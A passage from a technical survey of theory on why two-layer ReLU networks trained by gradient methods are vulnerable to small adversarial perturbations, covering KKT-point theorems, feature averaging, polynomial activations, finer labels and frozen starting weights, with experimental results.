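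The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a loss low enough for the convergence theorem to apply. A wider network can represent the robust solution, but that solution is still not a KKT point.

### How the proof works

The KKT conditions say what each neuron must be made of:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active at xᵢ, 0 if its input there is negative, and some number between 0 and 1 if its input is exactly zero. So each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training points, and its bias is the sum of the same coefficients.

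This excludes the robust network. If a neuron contains a single training point xⱼ with coefficient β, its weights are βxⱼ and its bias is β. At xⱼ, the weights contribute βd to the neuron's input and the bias contributes only β, with the same sign. The neurons in the robust network instead need a bias that cancels half of the weights' contribution.

The next step is to show that every training point scores exactly 1. If a point scored more than 1, its λᵢ would be zero, so it would not appear in any neuron. Its score would then come entirely from its small overlaps with other points, so at least one of those points would have a very large coefficient. But a point's overlap with itself is d, far more than its overlap with any other point, so the point with the largest coefficient would also score more than 1. Its coefficient would then be zero, which is a contradiction.

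So no training point can be left out. For simplicity, we assume every output weight is +1 or −1 and call the neurons positive or negative accordingly. In the example with 100 points, each positive point needs a total coefficient of about 1/10,000 across the positive neurons to reach a score of 1, and each negative point needs about the same across the negative neurons.

Moving a positive training point in the direction −Σ yᵢxᵢ takes it away from all the positive points and towards all the negative ones. In the weights of positive neurons, positive points appear with a plus sign and negative points with a minus sign, so the move lowers these neurons' inputs. The signs are reversed in negative neurons, so their inputs rise. The limit on m keeps the overlaps between different training points too small to change this.

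Raising a neuron's input has no effect while the neuron is off. The robust network resists the same attack because the inputs to its opposing neurons start at −1, so those neurons stay off until the perturbation is long. At a KKT point, the inputs to the opposing neurons cannot start that far below zero. If a neuron is off at xᵢ, then xᵢ has coefficient zero in that neuron's weight vector, and only the small overlaps with other points and the small bias can make its input negative. In the example, a step of length 0.1 is enough to raise the inputs of all the negative neurons to at least zero.

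From there, every step lowers the output. The coefficients in the negative neurons add up to at least about 50/10,000, because there are 50 negative points to fit, so subtracting η Σ yᵢxᵢ lowers the output by at least about 50η. With η = 0.02 the output reaches zero. Since Σ yᵢxᵢ has length 1,000, this perturbation has length about 20, and another 20 takes the output to −1.

These numbers come from the intermediate steps of the proof. The final bound is much looser. Its constant is 18√2/c, which in this example would allow a perturbation of length 509, longer than the distance between the points. The intermediate estimate is more realistic. In the bias-free network from the table, a perturbation in the same direction reaches the boundary at length 19.6.

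### The same perturbation for every example and every network

The vector z is the same, except for its sign, for every training point the attacker wants to change. Vardi and colleagues relate this to universal adversarial perturbations, single perturbations that change a network's predictions on many inputs. z points in the direction of the sum of the positive training points minus the sum of the negative ones. This direction depends only on the training data, so it works against every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach on that data. This resembles transferability, the observation that perturbations designed for one network often fool others.

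An attacker could therefore find the direction from labelled data alone. Shah and colleagues' slab experiments suggested that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks all rely on the same simple feature, whereas here they all respond to the same sum of features. Both explanations require the networks to have learned similar things from the data, even if their weights differ.

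### Experiments with larger datasets and different widths

The limit on m is severe for random points. In 10,000 dimensions, random points of length 100 typically overlap enough that the condition allows only about a dozen of them. With so few points, the proof's intermediate steps give a perturbation of length about 110, more than twice what the robust network withstands. The experiments are therefore important evidence for datasets of ordinary size.

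Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on random points with random labels. The dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000, and the number of points was d^0.5, d^0.8, d, d^1.2 or d^1.5, so the largest dataset had about 31,600 points. The theorem covers only roughly the smallest of these sizes, d^0.5.

Since no real run reaches a KKT point exactly, they counted a training point as on the margin if its score was within 10% of the lowest. In the four larger settings, at least 92% of the points were on the margin. They then moved these points along the direction from the theorem, computed from the points on the margin, and recorded the shortest length that changed the network's label for every one of them. This length was well below √d in every setting.

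They also varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, with as many training points as dimensions, and the length of the perturbation hardly changed. This agrees with the theorem, although these datasets were much larger than the proof allows.

The width experiment is better evidence that training causes the fragility, because many of its networks had at least one neuron per training point and so could have represented the robust solution. The network trained on 31,600 points had only 1,000 neurons, far fewer than the robust construction needs. Its fragility shows that the attack still works on large datasets, but the network may have been too small to be robust.

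A second version of the theorem allows datasets of any size by placing the conditions only on the points on the margin, which score exactly 1. All other points have λᵢ = 0 and do not appear in the formulas for the weights, so they can form clusters and have different lengths. However, the guarantee covers only the points on the margin, and Frei and colleagues note that it is hard to know in advance when these points will meet the conditions.

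### New examples from Gaussian clusters

Frei and colleagues replaced the individual training points with clusters. Each example comes from one of k clusters, chosen at random, and equals the cluster's centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. All the examples in a cluster have the same label. The centres have length √d and σ is at most 1, so the noise is at most about as long as the centre.

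The main assumption limits the number of clusters and the correlation between them together:

k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10,

where p is now the largest |μᵢ·μⱼ| over pairs of different centres. Three cases illustrate what this permits, ignoring logarithmic factors:

- With random centres and σ = 1, there can be about √d clusters.
- With perpendicular centres and σ = 1/√d, there can be about d clusters.
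- With only a few clusters, the overlaps between centres can be a fixed fraction of d.

The training set needs at least k ln²(d) examples, so that it very probably includes some from every cluster. It can be much larger than the number of dimensions, which removes a major limitation of the earlier theorem. (There is still an upper limit, but it grows faster than any power of d.)

Under these conditions, the theorems hold at every KKT point for almost every training set. The network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, even if it has far more parameters than training examples. But adding or subtracting a single vector z = η Σ yⱼμⱼ, whose length is of order √(d/(c²k)), changes the network's prediction on nearly all new examples. Here c is the share of clusters with the rarer label, while in the earlier theorem it was a share of training points.

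A robust network exists for this data too, with one neuron per cluster, wⱼ = 4μⱼ/d and bⱼ = −2. On almost every new example, it withstands perturbations of length √d/8. Its weights and biases are twice as large as in the earlier construction for perpendicular points, which allows for the noise.

The trained network is both accurate and fragile because every cluster contributes a comparable amount to its weights. For each cluster, Frei and colleagues add up the coefficients of its training points over all the neurons whose output weight has the same sign as the cluster's label, weighting each coefficient by the size of the output weight. Their upper and lower bounds on these totals differ by a factor of less than five. A new example overlaps strongly with the training points in its own cluster and only weakly with the others, and since every cluster's total is substantial, its own cluster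 determines the sign of the output. But because the totals are balanced, a perturbation with a small component along every cluster centre changes the output through all the clusters together.

The direction of z now depends on the cluster centres, not on the particular training set. Two networks trained on separate samples from the same clusters are therefore vulnerable to the same perturbation. This is closer to what Szegedy and colleagues observed, since their perturbations also fooled a network trained on a different part of the data.

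A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the closest training example, avoids this problem. When σ = 1/√d, examples from the same cluster lie within a distance of order 1 of each other, while different clusters are a distance of order √d apart. Like the trained network, the nearest-neighbour classifier labels new examples correctly, but changing its prediction takes a perturbation of order √d. A robust classifier can therefore be built from these data without knowing the cluster centres.

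Frei and colleagues also compare their result with proofs by Bubeck and others that a network with too few parameters must be very sensitive to its inputs if it fits its training data. Those proofs suggest that robustness may require a large network. On clustered data, however, gradient flow approaches a fragile solution even when the network is large.

### The scale at which the theorems apply

The theorems describe how fragility grows with the dimension and the number of clusters, but their conditions can be very hard to meet at realistic sizes. With σ = 1, even two perpendicular centres satisfy the assumption on the clusters only if the data have at least about 1.4 million dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and σ = 0.01, the assumption allows at most 26 clusters, so the 100-point example with that much noise does not satisfy it.

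The constants in the proof by Frei and colleagues are also loose. Even with perpendicular centres, almost no noise and balanced labels, the proof requires more than 9,000 clusters before its perturbation is shorter than √d/8, the length that the robust network withstands. The experiments with random points suggest that real networks may well be fragile with far fewer clusters, but the proof does not establish this.

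With only a few clusters, such as one for each class, the theorems do not show fragility. The length √(d/(c²k)) is shorter than order √d only if c²k is large, so there must be many clusters and neither label can be too rare.

The proofs also depend on the length of the inputs, because they treat each bias as a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, which is tiny compared with an input of length √d. If we scaled the training points to length 1, the first theorem's condition would become m ≤ 2/(3(p + 1)), which no dataset satisfies. The argument would still work at that scale for a network without biases. Scaling the inputs does not change which classifiers are robust relative to the size of the data, but it changes how much a useful bias adds to the norm that the margin problem minimizes.

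### Other norms, architectures and data

Both theorems concern ℓ2 perturbations. A perturbation's sup-norm is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, but whether it is small compared with the best possible sup-norm radius depends on the centres. Suppose the 100 points in the earlier example have random coordinates of +1 and −1, which makes them nearly perpendicular. The sum-of-points classifier then typically has a sup-norm radius of about 0.125, while the network with one neuron per point has a radius of about 0.5. This example shows the same kind of fragility in the sup-norm, but neither theorem guarantees it in general.

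The proofs also require a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Vardi and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open question. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that, even with one hidden layer, replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version of it can make gradient flow favour robust networks on similar data.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, determined the largest ℓ2 attack that any classifier can withstand while remaining accurate on Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1. They also proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds a classifier that reaches this limit. They describe the earlier finding for ordinary ReLU networks, with centres of this length, as fragility to attacks of order 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters. For 100 clusters, that is about a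 tenth of a centre's length, as in the example above.

The assumption on the clusters implies that a linear classifier, the sum of centres, separates nearly all the data. Image classes in general do not have this property. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including cases where no linear classifier separates the classes.

A pretrained network's internal representations of photographs may fit the cluster model better than the photographs themselves do. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use approximate clusters in these representations to build classifiers with proven robustness. They design their classifiers to use the clusters, whereas the theorems by Frei and colleagues concern ordinary training on clustered data.

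### The limit and real training runs

When training stops, a network may be more or less robust than the KKT point it is approaching. The experiments by Vardi and colleagues do not resolve this, because they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰ and ordinary training stops much earlier. They started with a learning rate of 0.00001 and multiplied it by 1.1 every 100 steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network with two neurons and two training points. The network is as robust as possible in the limit, and also before training begins if the biases start at zero and the two weights have the right signs. Unequal starting weights then push the boundary off centre early in training, and it returns very slowly.

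Of 10,000 gradient descent runs from random starting points, 2,368 fitted both examples. In about a tenth of these successful runs, the imbalance was so large that coming within 0.01 of the best radius would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. On clustered data, the limit is a fragile network instead, so slow convergence could in principle leave the network more robust than the theorem predicts. We can't determine from the KKT conditions whether this happens, because they don't describe the path that training takes.

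## How hidden neurons come to average features, and two ways to prevent it

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent on clustered data from the first step. They proved that the hidden neurons of a ReLU network soon point towards the mean of all the cluster centres in a class, and that the network is already fragile at that stage. They call this feature averaging because each neuron learns a mixture of many class features instead of just one. Researchers have found two ways to prevent it on the same kind of data: changing the activation function, and training on labels that identify the cluster as well as the class.

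### How a neuron comes to point at the mean

The data are Gaussian clusters like those of Frei and colleagues, except that the k centres μⱼ are exactly perpendicular. The noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, so a noise vector is about as long as a centre. Roughly half the clusters are positive and the rest are negative. The network has 2m hidden ReLU neurons, half with an output weight of 1/m (the positive neurons) and half with −1/m. Training changes only the hidden weights and biases, which start at very small random values.

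At the start every output is close to zero, so the logistic loss gives all n training examples nearly the same influence. The first step adds to a positive neuron's weights about

η/(2nm) × (sum of its active positive examples − sum of its active negative examples),

where η is the step size and an example is active if it gives the neuron a positive input. Because the noise is so large, every neuron starts out active on some examples from every cluster. The first step therefore adds a multiple of every positive centre and subtracts a multiple of every negative one. The starting weights are so small that this step outweighs them. After it, every positive neuron is active on every positive training example, and every negative neuron on every negative one.

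From then on, each positive example pushes all the positive neurons in the same way, and the differences left over from the first step become negligible as the weights grow. The clusters also stay balanced, because the loss gives more influence to examples with lower scores, so a cluster that falls behind catches up. Li and colleagues prove that the coefficients of all the positive centres in a positive neuron grow together, roughly like log(ηt) after t steps, while the coefficients of the negative centres stay close to zero. The neuron therefore ends up pointing in the direction of the mean of the positive centres.

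The noise helps make the averaging complete. If every example lay exactly at its cluster's centre, a neuron that started inactive on one cluster would receive no gradient from it, and would average only the clusters on which it was active.

### The theorem and the conjecture it settles

The theorem assumes that d is at least of order k¹⁰, n at least of order k⁷ and m of order k. The step size is at most of order 1/d², and the variance of the starting weights is at most of order η/k⁵. Then, with probability approaching 1, the following holds after any number of steps between about 1/η and about e^√k:

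- The network classifies nearly all new examples correctly.
- The weights of every positive neuron are close to λ Σ μⱼ/d, summed over the positive clusters, with the same λ for all neurons. The negative neurons have the same form, and all biases are close to zero.
- A perturbation of length of order √(d/k) changes the prediction on nearly every new example.

Up to rescaling, such a network computes

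F(x) = σ(Σ₊ μⱼ·x) − σ(Σ₋ μⱼ·x),

where σ is the ReLU and the two sums run over the positive and negative clusters. The attack from the earlier example with 100 perpendicular points also works on F, and from a cluster centre it reaches the boundary at length √(d/k).

Min and Vidal conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) that a ReLU network approaches F when trained from small starting weights. Li and colleagues show that, after rescaling, the difference between the trained network and F vanishes for all inputs of length √d. This proves the conjecture in their setting but not quite in the original one, where gradient flow also trains the output weights.

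### What a finite-time analysis adds

On the data Li and colleagues studied, the network is already fragile after about 1/η steps, so it is no more robust when people actually stop training than it is in the limit. The KKT theorems had left that question open. Li and colleagues' result also identifies the weights, whereas the KKT conditions only restrict them.

In other respects the finite-time result is narrower than the KKT theorems, since it restricts the network's width and starting weights and requires exactly perpendicular centres. The sizes it requires are also far from practical. With every constant set to 1, ten clusters would need 10 billion dimensions and 10 million examples. For k clusters, the theorem covers training from step k²⁰ or later to about step e^√k, so if we ignore logarithmic factors, it covers no steps at all when there are fewer than about 46,000 clusters.

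The experiments suggest that averaging does not depend on these extreme values. Li and colleagues trained a network with ten neurons on 1,000 examples from ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. After 100 steps, each neuron had nearly equal cosines with the five centres of its own class and smaller cosines with the other five. Averaging persisted with 50,000 examples, with centres that were not quite perpendicular, and with centres whose lengths ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard value.

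It depended on small steps and small starting weights, and Li and colleagues conclude that both assumptions are necessary. But larger starting weights would not fix the problem, because the theorem by Frei and colleagues still applies to the limit.

### A polynomial ReLU that penalises the angle

The first remedy, from *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version. The network becomes

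f(x) = Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)^p / ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1),

which is an ordinary ReLU network when p = 1. For an input of length 1, each term equals

vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x) × cos(x, wⱼ)^(p−1).

The response is therefore the ordinary response times a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron. With p = 3, an input at 60 degrees to the neuron produces a quarter of the ordinary response, and one at 80 degrees produces 3% of it. Dividing by ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1) keeps the network homogeneous of order 2 for every p.

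The penalty changes where neurons go early in training, while their weights are still small. In this alignment phase the neurons turn towards certain directions but hardly grow, and smaller starting weights make the phase longer. For training points at the cluster centres, now scaled to length 1, a positive neuron w turns towards

Σ yₖ μₖ p cos(μₖ, w)^(p−1),

summed over the centres on which it is active. With p = 1 every active centre pulls equally hard, however far away it is. With a larger p the nearest centre pulls hardest.

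Suppose two positive centres are at right angles, and a neuron lies between them, 30 degrees from the first and 60 degrees from the second. With p = 1, the pull is towards the mean, at 45 degrees. With p = 2, the pull is along the neuron's own direction, so it does not turn. With p = 3, the first centre has three times the weight of the second, so the pull is 18 degrees from the first centre. As the neuron turns, the imbalance grows, until the neuron points at the first centre.

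The size of the parameters leads to the same threshold at p = 2. To give K₁ positive centres a score of 1, a single neuron pointing at their mean needs ½‖θ‖² = K₁^(p/2), while K₁ neurons pointing at one centre each need K₁ in total. The table compares these costs for six centres:

| p | Pull on the neuron at 30 degrees | ½‖θ‖², one averaging neuron | ½‖θ‖², six separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
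| 1 | towards 45 degrees (the mean) | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2 | none | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | towards 18 degrees | 14.7 | 6 |

So when p is above 2, both the early pull and the margin problem favour separate features over their average. But if p is very large, the response is close to zero unless the input and the neuron are almost perfectly aligned, which leaves hardly any gradient to train with.

A similar change occurs in some regression problems. In *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, Simsek et al. (2025) study a target that depends on k directions, with dot product β between each pair. They prove that the solution that averages the directions is a saddle point when β is below a threshold c/(c+k), and a minimum when β is above it. Whether neurons average features can therefore depend on how similar the features are, as well as on the activation function.

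### The radii of two constructed classifiers

The 2024 paper proves its robustness results for two classifiers written down by hand. One is the averaging classifier F. The other gives each of the K clusters its own neuron:

F⁽ᵖ⁾(x) = Σ₊ σ(μₖ·x)^p − Σ₋ σ(μₖ·x)^p.

Both F and F⁽ᵖ⁾ are accurate on new examples if the noise is small enough for the dimension. But F fails against ℓ2 perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters. This length is about 0.32 for ten clusters and shrinks as K grows. When p is at least 2, F⁽ᵖ⁾ withstands any perturbation slightly shorter than √2/2, or about 0.71, regardless of K.

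Learning the centres separately accounts for only part of this difference. In the earlier example with 100 perpendicular points, separate ReLU neurons without biases raised the radius from 10 to just 14, because the small responses of the opposing neurons added up. Raising the responses to a power p prevents this. If each of 50 opposing neurons has an input of 0.1, their ReLU responses add up to 5, but cubing the responses (p = 3) reduces the sum to 0.05. The attacker then does better to move towards a single opposing centre, and the halfway point is at distance √2/2.

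### From conjecture to proof

The 2024 paper conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights leads to F when p = 1 and to F⁽ᵖ⁾ when p is at least 3 but not too large. It supported this with a theorem about the alignment phase on a simplified dataset containing only the cluster centres. In this phase, a positive neuron at a small fixed angle from the mean of the positive centres turns towards the mean when p = 1 and away from it when p is 3 or more. The theorem does not cover the rest of training.

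The accompanying experiments used networks with 2,000 neurons and data with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. After training, the neurons with the largest contributions pointed at the two class means in the ReLU network (p = 1) and at the ten cluster centres in the polynomial network (p = 3). With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became more vulnerable, as the 1/√K formula predicts, while the polynomial network remained robust.

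In 2025, Min and Vidal proved the polynomial half of the conjecture for every p above 2. No classifier can reliably withstand perturbations of length √2/2 on these data, and the trained network withstands perturbations almost that long. The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the cosine c between a neuron and its nearest centre grows at a rate of at least a constant times c^(p−1)(1 − c²), apart from small errors caused by noise, so it climbs towards 1. In the second, the neurons grow. The total squared length S of the neurons that point at a given centre changes at a rate of about S(1 − S) and settles near 1. The network is then close to F⁽ᵖ⁾.

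Several assumptions limit the result. The loss is the squared error instead of the logistic loss, every cluster contributes the same number of training examples, and each neuron's hidden weights start with the same length as its output weight. Each centre also needs at least one neuron that starts clearly closer to it than to any other centre of the class. Random starting weights do not satisfy this in high dimensions, because a random vector is almost equally far from all the centres. Min and Vidal report that training from random starting weights still finds the robust classifier in their experiments.

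The guarantee is also loose at moderate distances from the limit. By their formula, a network that differs from F⁽³⁾ by at most 0.001 on inputs of length 1 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.31, less than half of √2/2.

Another experiment compared the polynomial ReLU with other changes to the network. On data with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a two-layer ReLU network was fragile. Using four layers, the tanh activation or a linear classifier did not solve the problem, but the polynomial ReLU with p = 3 gave nearly optimal robustness.

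### The polynomial ReLU on real images

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* creates a task with hidden subclasses by training networks with 500 hidden neurons to classify MNIST digits as odd or even. Once the average image is subtracted, two pictures of the same digit usually have a strong positive correlation, and pictures of different digits have a small or negative one, so the digits roughly resemble perpendicular clusters. Robustness to sup-norm attacks increased with p. A second test used ten arbitrary superclasses made from the 256 object classes of Caltech256, with networks trained on features from a pretrained ResNet-152. Accuracy and robustness again increased with p.

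The paper also trained networks to recognise the ten digits themselves. The following accuracies, averaged over five runs on MNIST, appear to come from that task:

| p | No attack | Sup-norm 0.05 | Sup-norm 0.1 | ℓ2 radius 1 | ℓ2 radius 2 | ℓ1 radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 98.1% | 51.2% | 4.0% | 30.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 84.4% | 34.6% | 64.0% | 10.1% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 89.2% | 52.2% | 72.6% | 16.5% | 78.0% |
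| 4 | 98.0% | 91.3% | 63.7% | 77.5% | 23.9% | 80.7% |

These gains are large and come with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but the theory of averaging probably does not explain all of them. In most columns the biggest improvement comes from raising p from 1 to 2, although at p = 2 the early pull towards individual centres is absent. The gains also appear when the labels already identify the digit, so there are no known subclasses left to average. In the odd-or-even task, the neurons of the polynomial network did not learn individual digits. These networks also started from weights of ordinary size, while the theory requires very small ones.

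The 2024 paper suggests another explanation, that polynomial networks may be more robust because their hidden responses vary more. This is still a conjecture. The paper found that the hidden responses effectively occupy more directions in polynomial networks than in ReLU networks, where the responses to different examples of a class became more alike. *Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min et al., 2025) proves that an extreme form of this similarity, known as neural collapse, occurs in two-layer ReLU networks when examples with the same label are positively correlated and examples with different labels are negatively correlated.

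### Training on cluster labels

The second remedy keeps the ReLU and changes the labels. Li and colleagues train a network to predict which of the k clusters an example belongs to, and merge the clusters into two classes only after training. The network has k outputs, each the average of a few ReLU neurons without biases. A softmax turns the outputs fⱼ(x) into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The merged classifier adds the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones.

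With these labels, training on an example from cluster j raises output j and lowers all the others, including those for clusters of the same class. This moves the neurons behind output j towards μⱼ alone. Under the same assumptions about the data and the step size, Li and colleagues prove that after about k⁸/η steps, the weights of each of these neurons are close to λμⱼ/d. The merged classifier then labels nearly all new examples correctly, even under perturbations of length √d/10. This length is the same fraction of the distance between centres however many clusters there are.

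The softmax does the work that the power does in the polynomial ReLU. The sign of the merged classifier is the sign of

Σ₊ exp(fⱼ(x)) − Σ₋ exp(fⱼ(x)).

When the outputs are large, the largest exponential outweighs the others combined, so the classifier in effect gives x the label of the nearest cluster. Small increases in many other outputs cannot together change that label. Min and Vidal show that the most accurate classifier for their Gaussian clusters has the same form and is also nearly optimal in robustness.

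Cluster labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network whose output for cluster j depends on μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. For an example from cluster j, output j is about twice as large as the other outputs for the same class, so the network identifies every cluster correctly and its loss is almost zero. However, perturbations of order √(d/k) can make it misclassify examples. Gradient descent finds the robust network instead, so the same implicit bias that leads to averaging with two labels leads to separate features with k labels.

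### Experiments with finer labels

Li and colleagues compared networks trained on two labels with networks trained on ten, using their synthetic clusters, MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the two-label tasks, they split MNIST into odd and even digits, and CIFAR-10 into its first five and last five classes. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on the two image datasets. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent. As the perturbation grew, accuracy fell more slowly for the networks trained on ten labels, both under ℓ2 attacks on all three datasets and under sup-norm attacks on the image datasets.

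These experiments merged the ten classes by adding and subtracting the raw outputs, whereas the theorem uses the softmax probabilities. On the synthetic data, averaging all five centres in each class gives an ℓ2 radius of √(3072/10), or about 17.5. If a network learned the ten centres perfectly but an attacker could add up small responses in the raw outputs, its radius would be about 22.6, compared with about 39 for the nearest-cluster rule. The experiment may therefore understate how much cluster labels can help.

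Adversarial training on the two original labels also partly separated the features. It worked best with training perturbations of length 40, about the largest that any classifier could withstand here. Even then, the network was slightly less robust than the one trained on cluster labels.

### Do deep networks average features?

The most direct evidence comes from the last layers of deep networks. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer ReLU network, and trained only the new part. They defined each class's feature as the preceding layer's average response to that class. When the ten classes were grouped into two labels, each new neuron was about equally correlated with all five features under its label, but when each class had its own label, each group of neurons was correlated mainly with one feature. They obtained similar results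 with image representations from CLIP.

In these experiments the separate features existed before the new layers began to train, and earlier training with ten labels had helped to create them in the ResNet. The results therefore show that a shallow classifier trained on ready-made features averages them, but not that a deep network averages features as it learns them from pixels. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this with the networks they trained from scratch, but there they compared robustness and did not examine the hidden layers. Finer labels could have improved robustness in some way other than by preventing averaging.

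Gandelsman and others, whose work Li and colleagues also cite, found that single neurons in CLIP respond to several unrelated concepts. They combined such concepts to generate a picture of a cat, with elephants in the background, to which CLIP assigned a higher probability of being a dog (65%) than a cat (35%). An attacker can exploit this mixing of features, but the attack replaces the whole scene instead of perturbing an image slightly, and the mixed concepts need not belong to one class.

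### Are finer labels available?

In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the finer labels already existed because the researchers had created the coarse task by merging known classes. Most datasets have only one level of labels. Using finer labels on CIFAR-10 itself would require dividing classes such as "cat" or "truck" into subclasses, and nobody knows which division would match the features a network averages. In the theorem's data, an algorithm could find the clusters without any labels, since examples from the same cluster have far larger inner products than examples from different clusters, but photographs rarely separate so cleanly.

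Labels for the parts of an object are a more practical form of detail. Li and colleagues point to two studies, by Sitawarin and others and by Xiao Li and others, in which networks that learned to recognise objects from labelled parts were more robust. To create these labels, people must outline the parts in many images, which takes much more work than naming the object.

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on the ten labels used as the finer labels in the merged-class experiments, but Basile and colleagues showed with their attacks that these networks are still very fragile. If averaging causes this fragility too, it must involve features within each class or features that several classes share. The merged-class experiments do not test either possibility.

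## Directions in which the data barely vary

Feature averaging makes a network fragile along features in the data, but a network can also be fragile in directions in which its training inputs never vary. If every training image has the same black border, the network gets no example of how to respond to a faint pattern there. Its random starting weights still produce some response, and training may leave that response in place for an attacker to exploit.

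### Weights that keep their starting values

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies the extreme case, in which all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace P. The network is N(x) = Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with m hidden ReLU neurons and no biases. The output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. The hidden weights start at random values with the standard variance of 1/d, where d is the input dimension, and gradient descent trains them on the logistic loss.

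For one example x with label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to wⱼ is

−y vⱼ sⱼ x / (1 + e^(yN(x))),

where sⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active at x and 0 otherwise. This is a multiple of x, so every training step adds a combination of training inputs to wⱼ, and the part of wⱼ outside P never changes.

These frozen parts have no effect on the network's output on the data, because wⱼ·x does not depend on them when x lies in P. If we set them all to zero, the network's predictions on P stay the same, and no perturbation perpendicular to P can change its output. So there is a network with the same architecture and accuracy that is completely robust in these directions, but training does not find it.

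### How close the boundary comes

Suppose P leaves out g of the d input dimensions, and k of the m neurons are active at an input x. The component of the output's gradient with respect to x that is orthogonal to P is the sum, over the active neurons, of vⱼ times the frozen part of wⱼ. Each frozen part is a random vector of length about √(g/d), so the sum has length about √(kg/(md)). Melamed and colleagues prove that this length is at least √(kg/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−g/16).

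For example, take inputs of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, with half the dimensions unused and half the neurons active. The gradient outside P then has length about 0.5. If the output keeps changing at that rate, an input with a score of 5 is only 10 away from the boundary, a tenth of its length.

A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that the boundary is near, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that a perturbation exists. It is perpendicular to P, it changes the predicted class, and its length is at most

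8√2 × |N(x)| × (m/k′) × √(d/g),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the predicted class. They argue that training effectively stops once the lowest scores reach about log²(d), so for large d this length is much smaller than √d, the typical length of an input.

The proof requires g to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), so the network in the example can have at most 12 neurons. If a quarter of the neurons are active and oppose the predicted class, the bound for a score of 5 is 320, more than three times the length of the input. At this size, the gradient estimate is more informative than the theorem.

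The direction of the perturbation is the sum of the frozen parts of the negative neurons minus the same sum for the positive neurons. Apart from its sign, it is the same for every input. It comes from the starting weights, unlike the universal perturbations in the KKT theorems, which come from the training data. A network with different starting weights would have a different direction, so frozen weights cannot explain why attacks often transfer between networks.

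Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) point out in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that this fragility disappears in the limit of training. At a KKT point of the margin problem, every weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it has no part outside P. The frozen parts do not shrink during training, but the trained parts grow until the frozen ones are negligible by comparison. This takes a very long time because the distance to the boundary in the example is about twice the score, and the score grows only roughly like log t.

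### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

Since the fragility comes from the starting weights, making them smaller reduces it. If they have standard deviation β, the gradient outside P is at most β√(2kg/m) with high probability. Melamed and colleagues suggest β = 1/(d√2), which keeps this gradient below 1/√d. By the same rough estimate, an attacker would then need a perturbation about as long as the input. In 10,000 dimensions, using this β amounts to dividing the usual starting weights by 141.

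The second remedy is ℓ2 regularization (weight decay), which adds ½λ times the squared length of the hidden weights to the loss. The data still don't affect the frozen parts, but the penalty multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size. After T steps they are (1 − ηλ)^T times their original size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a 141-fold reduction takes about 99,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues illustrate both remedies with seven points on a diagonal line in the plane. After ordinary training, the decision boundary of a two-layer network lay close to the points, on either side of the line. When they divided the starting weights by three or added weight decay, the boundary lay much further from the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. A five-layer network behaved the same way, although the theory does not cover it.

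They also trained three-layer networks on two larger datasets: random points on a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data subspace, but made almost no difference for attacks within the subspace.

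Smaller starting weights therefore do not help against feature averaging, which makes a network fragile in directions that the data do use.

### Boundary tilting

Real images lie close to a small subspace, but not exactly in it. Melamed and colleagues report that 95% of the variance lies in 216 directions for CIFAR-10 and 153 for MNIST. Most of the remaining directions have some variance, though very little.

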